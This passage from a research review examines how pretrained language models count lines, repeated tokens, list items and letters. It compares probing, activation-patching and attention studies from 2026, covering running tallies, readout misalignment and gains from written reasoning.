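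*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) supports the comparison step with evidence from a different task. It identifies a circuit in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a target length. The paper first isolates this circuit in a task where the model has to write a sentence of a fixed length ending in a given word, then shows that the model also uses it in several other tasks. The circuit's geometry matches that of the line-break circuit. Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

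Results for other ordered quantities are mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The average vectors for bracket depth and table column varied mainly along one direction, and those for indentation varied mainly along two or three. Those for number size formed no clear ordered path.

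Even the bracket result is weak evidence for a curve like Haiku's. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 had a distinct vector, but the vectors for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical. Probes identified the exact depth on new examples only 53% to 57% of the time. Bassi and Tomar attribute the simple geometry to the bracket token itself encoding depth, but the token alone cannot determine depth because the same bracket can occur at any depth.

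## Counting repeated tokens and list items in pretrained language models

When a pretrained language model miscounts a list, it may never have computed the right count, or it may have computed the count and failed to report it. Several studies from 2026 support the second explanation because the correct count could be read from a model's internal vectors even when its answer was wrong. Some of these results have simpler explanations, but a few experiments show that models have at least a rough count that they don't report.

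These studies focused more on where the model stores the count than on how it computes it. None of the experiments below measured whether attention to the BOS token falls as 1/(n + 1) when items are added, but some of their results are still relevant to whether models count by uniform attention.

The models are all open, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may have lower error rates.

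### What probes and patching can show

A linear probe predicts the count from a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector. It can show that the vector contains this information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the count. In a list of repeated words, for example, each extra word makes the prompt longer, so a vector that encodes position is enough to predict the count. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, raise a similar objection for models that answer questions about images. They say a probe can reach over 99% accuracy on simple synthetic images before the model has processed the input.

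Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects a model's answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a vector from one run into the other, and check how the answer changes. If a vector from the run on a seven-item list makes the model answer "seven" for a four-item list, that vector influences the count. The experiment doesn't show which part of the vector matters or how attention produced it.

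Shan and colleagues used both methods on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in a task that required counting records scattered through a long passage. At each record, a probe predicted how many records had appeared so far, with an R² of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma. But shifting the last record's vectors along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the model's answer.

Patching can also be uninformative. Copying the last layer's vector at the answer position from another prompt transferred that prompt's count in 96% of cases for Qwen and 100% for Gemma. The output layer predicts the next token from that vector alone, so a high transfer rate was almost guaranteed.

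### Repeated words and a late wrong answer

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list of ten copies of "apple", separated by spaces, and asked how many there were. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14.

Probes at the last token predicted the count almost perfectly in the models that failed. However, Venkatesh fitted them to only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and the prompts got longer as the count rose, so the probes may have relied on the token's position rather than the count.

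To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the vectors from earlier layers. In each of the three failing models, an MLP 85% to 93% of the way through the network made the wrong number the top candidate, and it stayed on top through the final layer. Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correct count.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B don't support this well. Before the MLP, the top number was 12 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. Removing the MLP's output left the answer at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and changed it to 16 for lists of 12 and 15.

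The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is better. Venkatesh replaced the late MLP's output with its average output on lists of ten different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 copies, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, all within one of the correct count. The replacement was the same for every list, so the differences between these answers came from the rest of the network, which must have had an approximate count.

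The format of the list also affected the counts. With commas between the words, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B counted ten copies correctly. Llama-3.2-1B still output 8 with commas, but its count was correct when the repeated item was the digit 1 or 0.

Venkatesh also measured how evenly the last token attended to the ten words. The average entropy was equivalent to attention spread equally over about eight or nine words, so attention was fairly uniform. But this calculation excluded the BOS token, which received more attention than any other token at every layer. The BOS token could be a reference for counting or an ordinary attention sink.

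### When the output layer cannot read the count

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that models miscount because the direction that encodes the count is perpendicular to the output layer's rows of weights for the digits. That layer has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector, so moving along the count direction doesn't change which digit has the highest logit.

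Garcia tested Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3 models with questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. In Qwen3-8B, probes reached an R² of 0.997. Prompt length alone can't explain the probe results, because passage length and the number of other animals varied independently of the count. The probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.016 with the rows for number tokens, about the same as the 0.013 for random directions.

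Garcia then tried several interventions on Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy when the model had to choose among the digits 1 to 9 and when it could write any token.

| Intervention | Digits only | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrain the nine digit rows | 60.7% | 0% |
| Train small additions to the query and value matrices | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| Answer with the probe's prediction | 98.7% | 96.0% |

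Retraining the digit rows did not help with free writing because other tokens, such as spaces and newlines, still scored higher than the digits. Garcia therefore treats this retraining as a diagnostic test and proposes the change to the attention weights, which trains 7.67 million parameters, as the practical repair.

This repair's success doesn't prove that the original model had a usable count, because training the attention weights on counting questions could have taught it a new way to count. The mismatch in early layers is also weak evidence, because later layers can move information into other directions before it reaches the output. Garcia did find low alignment in the last five layers of Qwen3-8B, although two of the four methods for finding the count direction gave values about three times the random level.

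The experiments concern how a model reads out the count, so they don't show how attention computed it. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues) also attributes errors on single-digit counts to the geometry of the readout. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) does the same for vision-language models.

### Letters inside words

Counting the letters in a word is a different problem, because a word such as "distribution" may be a single token, whose letters have no positions of their own for attention to count. The model has to get the spelling from the token's embedding. If the word has several tokens, the model also has to combine their letter counts.

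*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and instruction-tuned models scored around 40%. Qwen and Gemma base models almost always answered 1.

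At the last token of the word, probes predicted the number of letters with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, including for words they had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that models encode the count early and suppress it late. When Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, its last two layers widened the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and the correct answer by about 21 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened it by about 7.5 points.

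Neither result shows that the model had computed the answer to the question. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probes could succeed if the vector encoded the word's spelling, even if the model never selected the letter it was asked about. The probability gap grows whenever a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, whether or not it favoured the right one earlier.

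Activation patching revealed no head dedicated to this task. Small effects were spread over many heads and layers, which doesn't fit a clear running tally either.

### Models with similar errors can need different repairs

If one defect caused all these failures, different models should make similar mistakes on the same lists. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* with 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items separated by spaces. Their seven main models had 14 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows results for four of them on lists of common English words. The third column gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the lists that the model got wrong.

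| Model | Model accuracy | Probe accuracy on the model's errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.4% | 85.1% | A nearby even number |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 90.2% | A nearby even number, usually too low |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 95.3% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 96.4% | Too low |

Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of lists of 11, where it tended to answer 12. A steady loss of precision would lower accuracy gradually as lists got longer, so it cannot explain this sudden drop.

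The number of tokens doesn't explain the errors either. Lists of random strings had about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words, yet all seven models counted their items more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. This also suggests that the models don't simply convert token position into an answer.

The probe results suggest that some form of the count survives, but a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15. If the count lay along a single straight direction, the probe should have worked on longer lists too. A curved code, like the one for line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could explain the failure, but Ait Hou and colleagues did not establish the code's shape.

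They also tried to correct the errors by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5. On lists with an odd number of items, this corrected 20% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors and 25% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but only 5.5% of Gemma's, although all three tend to answer with even numbers. In Qwen2.5-32B, it fixed 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Late MLPs therefore influence the errors, as in Venkatesh's experiments, but changing one isn't a general fix.

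Another possible cause is that models represent large counts too close together. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with about 30 billion parameters and found that the average vectors for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. The BOS weight also has smaller gaps between large counts, but so do many other ways of encoding a count, so this finding doesn't identify the mechanism.

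### A running tally from item to item

A model can also count by storing a tally at each item and adding one at the next. This differs from the BOS method, in which a head compares the current token with all the others at once. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for such a tally, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B.

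Their lists had one to nine items separated by commas, such as "apple, apple, apple". To read the running count at an item, they copied the item's vectors into a short prompt with one placeholder item and a counting question, then looked at the model's answer. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.96 for the sixth "apple" and 0.84 for the ninth.

In lists of different items, this worked only for the first few. At positions 7 to 9, the correct number had a probability of 0.05 to 0.12. The commas in the same lists were much more informative. The third comma gave the answer 4 with probability 1.00, and the eighth gave 9 with probability 0.90. The model seems to store the number of the next item at the comma. When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's vectors with those of the first comma, performance collapsed. This may be why adding commas helped two of Venkatesh's models.

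The clearest test of a running tally copied the vectors of the last k items in one list over those of the first k items in another. Suppose the first list has six items, the second has five, and k is 2. The second list then starts with the vectors from items 5 and 6 of the first, followed by three of its own. The model should answer 6 + 3 = 9 if each item adds one to the previous tally, but 5 if a head counts matching items.

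Hasani and colleagues scored the predicted change on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1. With the question before the list, the score was 0.90 for k = 2 and 0.71 for k = 3, which is strong evidence for a tally. For k = 1 it was only 0.23. They describe the counter as memoryless, meaning that it uses only the latest tally, but copying a single item should then have been enough. With the question after the list, the score never exceeded 0.16, so the evidence for a tally is limited to cases where the question comes first.

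Interrupted lists provide more evidence against a simple matching head. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the model's internal tally for apples was usually 4. A head that attends equally to all apples would include both groups, giving 6. However, the tally did not restart when only one other item separated the two groups of apples.

When Hasani and colleagues replaced the last item in a list with the last item of a shorter list, the model's answer tended to drop by only one, to the tally of the second-to-last item. The answer therefore did not always come from the last item, and the model seems to use the highest tally in the list.

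A running tally needs more layers than uniform attention. Within one layer, a position can read only what the previous layer stored at other positions. If each item adds one to its neighbour's tally, a list of n items needs about n layers, whereas a head with a BOS reference needs one layer for any n. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the counts from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layers 5 and 16, which fits a running tally better than uniform attention. Hasani and colleagues suggest that models count long lists poorly because their depth is limited, although a model could use fewer layers by adding up groups of items.

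Splitting the list avoids this limit because the model never has to count more items at once than one part contains. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (2026), Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had models count each part of a long list separately and then add the results. They found that the last item in each part stores that part's count. Certain attention heads carry these counts to the written intermediate steps, and the model adds them at the end.

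The same approach works for images. When Hasani, Izadi and colleagues drew lines dividing an image into four regions, a vision-language model's accuracy at counting 10 to 20 objects rose from 10.0% to 50.4% without written reasoning. With written reasoning but no lines, accuracy was only 15.3%.

### Broad attention in direct answers

Shan and colleagues' task comes closest to testing uniform attention in pretrained models. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answered directly, some heads attended to many of the records at once. The researchers converted the entropy of this attention into an effective number of equally attended records and divided it by the total number of records. The result was about 80% for the heads they selected, while perfectly uniform attention would give 100%.

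The predicted count depends on these heads. Turning them off changed it by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers. But Shan and colleagues selected the heads partly for their broad attention and did not test whether they use BOS as a reference.

These heads might not need one. Each record's vector contains a noisy estimate of how many records have appeared so far. If these running counts were exact, a uniform average over N records would be

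(1 + 2 + ... + N) / N = (N + 1)/2,

and later layers could double this and subtract one to get N. Such a model would combine a tally with uniform attention. This remains a possibility, since the experiments did not check what the heads average.

Whatever method the models use to count, it works poorly for larger counts. Across 12 groups of models, the median accuracy of direct answers on 1,000-token passages was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

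Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, used models' answers to test for uniform weighting. They showed seven models with up to 35 billion parameters a sequence of letters, one per conversational turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. One uniform average is enough to identify the majority letter. The standard sequence had 40 letters, with a difference of about four between the two counts. With 22 A's and 18 B's, for example, the proportion of A's is 0.55, which is above one half.

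Direct answers were still poor, and in all but the two conditions with the largest relative differences, the average loss was no better than that of a coin toss. Xue and colleagues estimated how much a letter at each position influenced the answer. The last letters had by far the most influence, the first few had a little, and those in the middle had almost none, whereas uniform averaging would have given every position the same influence.

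Small transformers can learn majority, so the architecture isn't the cause. The format may contribute, since the letters were spread over 40 turns, with a forced reply of "WAIT" after every letter but the last. Over ten games with feedback on each answer, the models became more confident but less accurate, and relied even more on the latest letters.

### Counting in written steps

When the same models could reason in writing before answering, accuracy improved and every letter had nearly the same influence. In the heads that Xue and colleagues examined, the final step still attended mostly to the first and last letters. In the reasoning they inspected, the models went through the letters again and wrote down intermediate counts, which the final step then used. The even influence therefore came from many separate steps rather than from one head with uniform attention. Longer sequences needed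 more reasoning text.

Shan and colleagues found a similar process in their record-counting task. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in the 12 groups of models. Before a model wrote down each record, certain heads attended mainly to that record in the passage. Turning these heads off made the models fail much more often to write the correct next record.

The vectors of the written list also encode the model's progress. In lists without numbers, Shan and colleagues replaced the vectors of one entry with those of the next. The model then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, as expected if it continued from the copied state. The state could be a count or a pointer to the last record found, because the copied vectors contained both kinds of information.

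After the list was complete, the models no longer needed the original records. Erasing the records' internal vectors left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the vectors of the written reasoning reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

A written list makes counting easier partly because its entries have clearer internal representations. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier identified an entry's place in the written list 98% of the time, compared with 46% for records in the original passage. But each step can still miss a record. If every step independently succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of finding all 20 records is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Shan and colleagues use this calculation to explain why reasoning models still make more errors when a long passage contains many records.

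Listing the items also removed most of the errors that Ait Hou and colleagues had found. When Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B had to list the items first, their accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies of counting letters in words that also attribute reliable counts to explicit reasoning rather than to scale or fine-tuning.

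Reasoning doesn't help on every task. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found no median improvement from reasoning when the items were identical. One possible reason is that identical items make it harder to find the next one, whereas the records in Shan and colleagues' passages named different cities. A model that can run code doesn't have to keep track of its place in the list, because a program can count the items exactly if the model passes it the list without errors.
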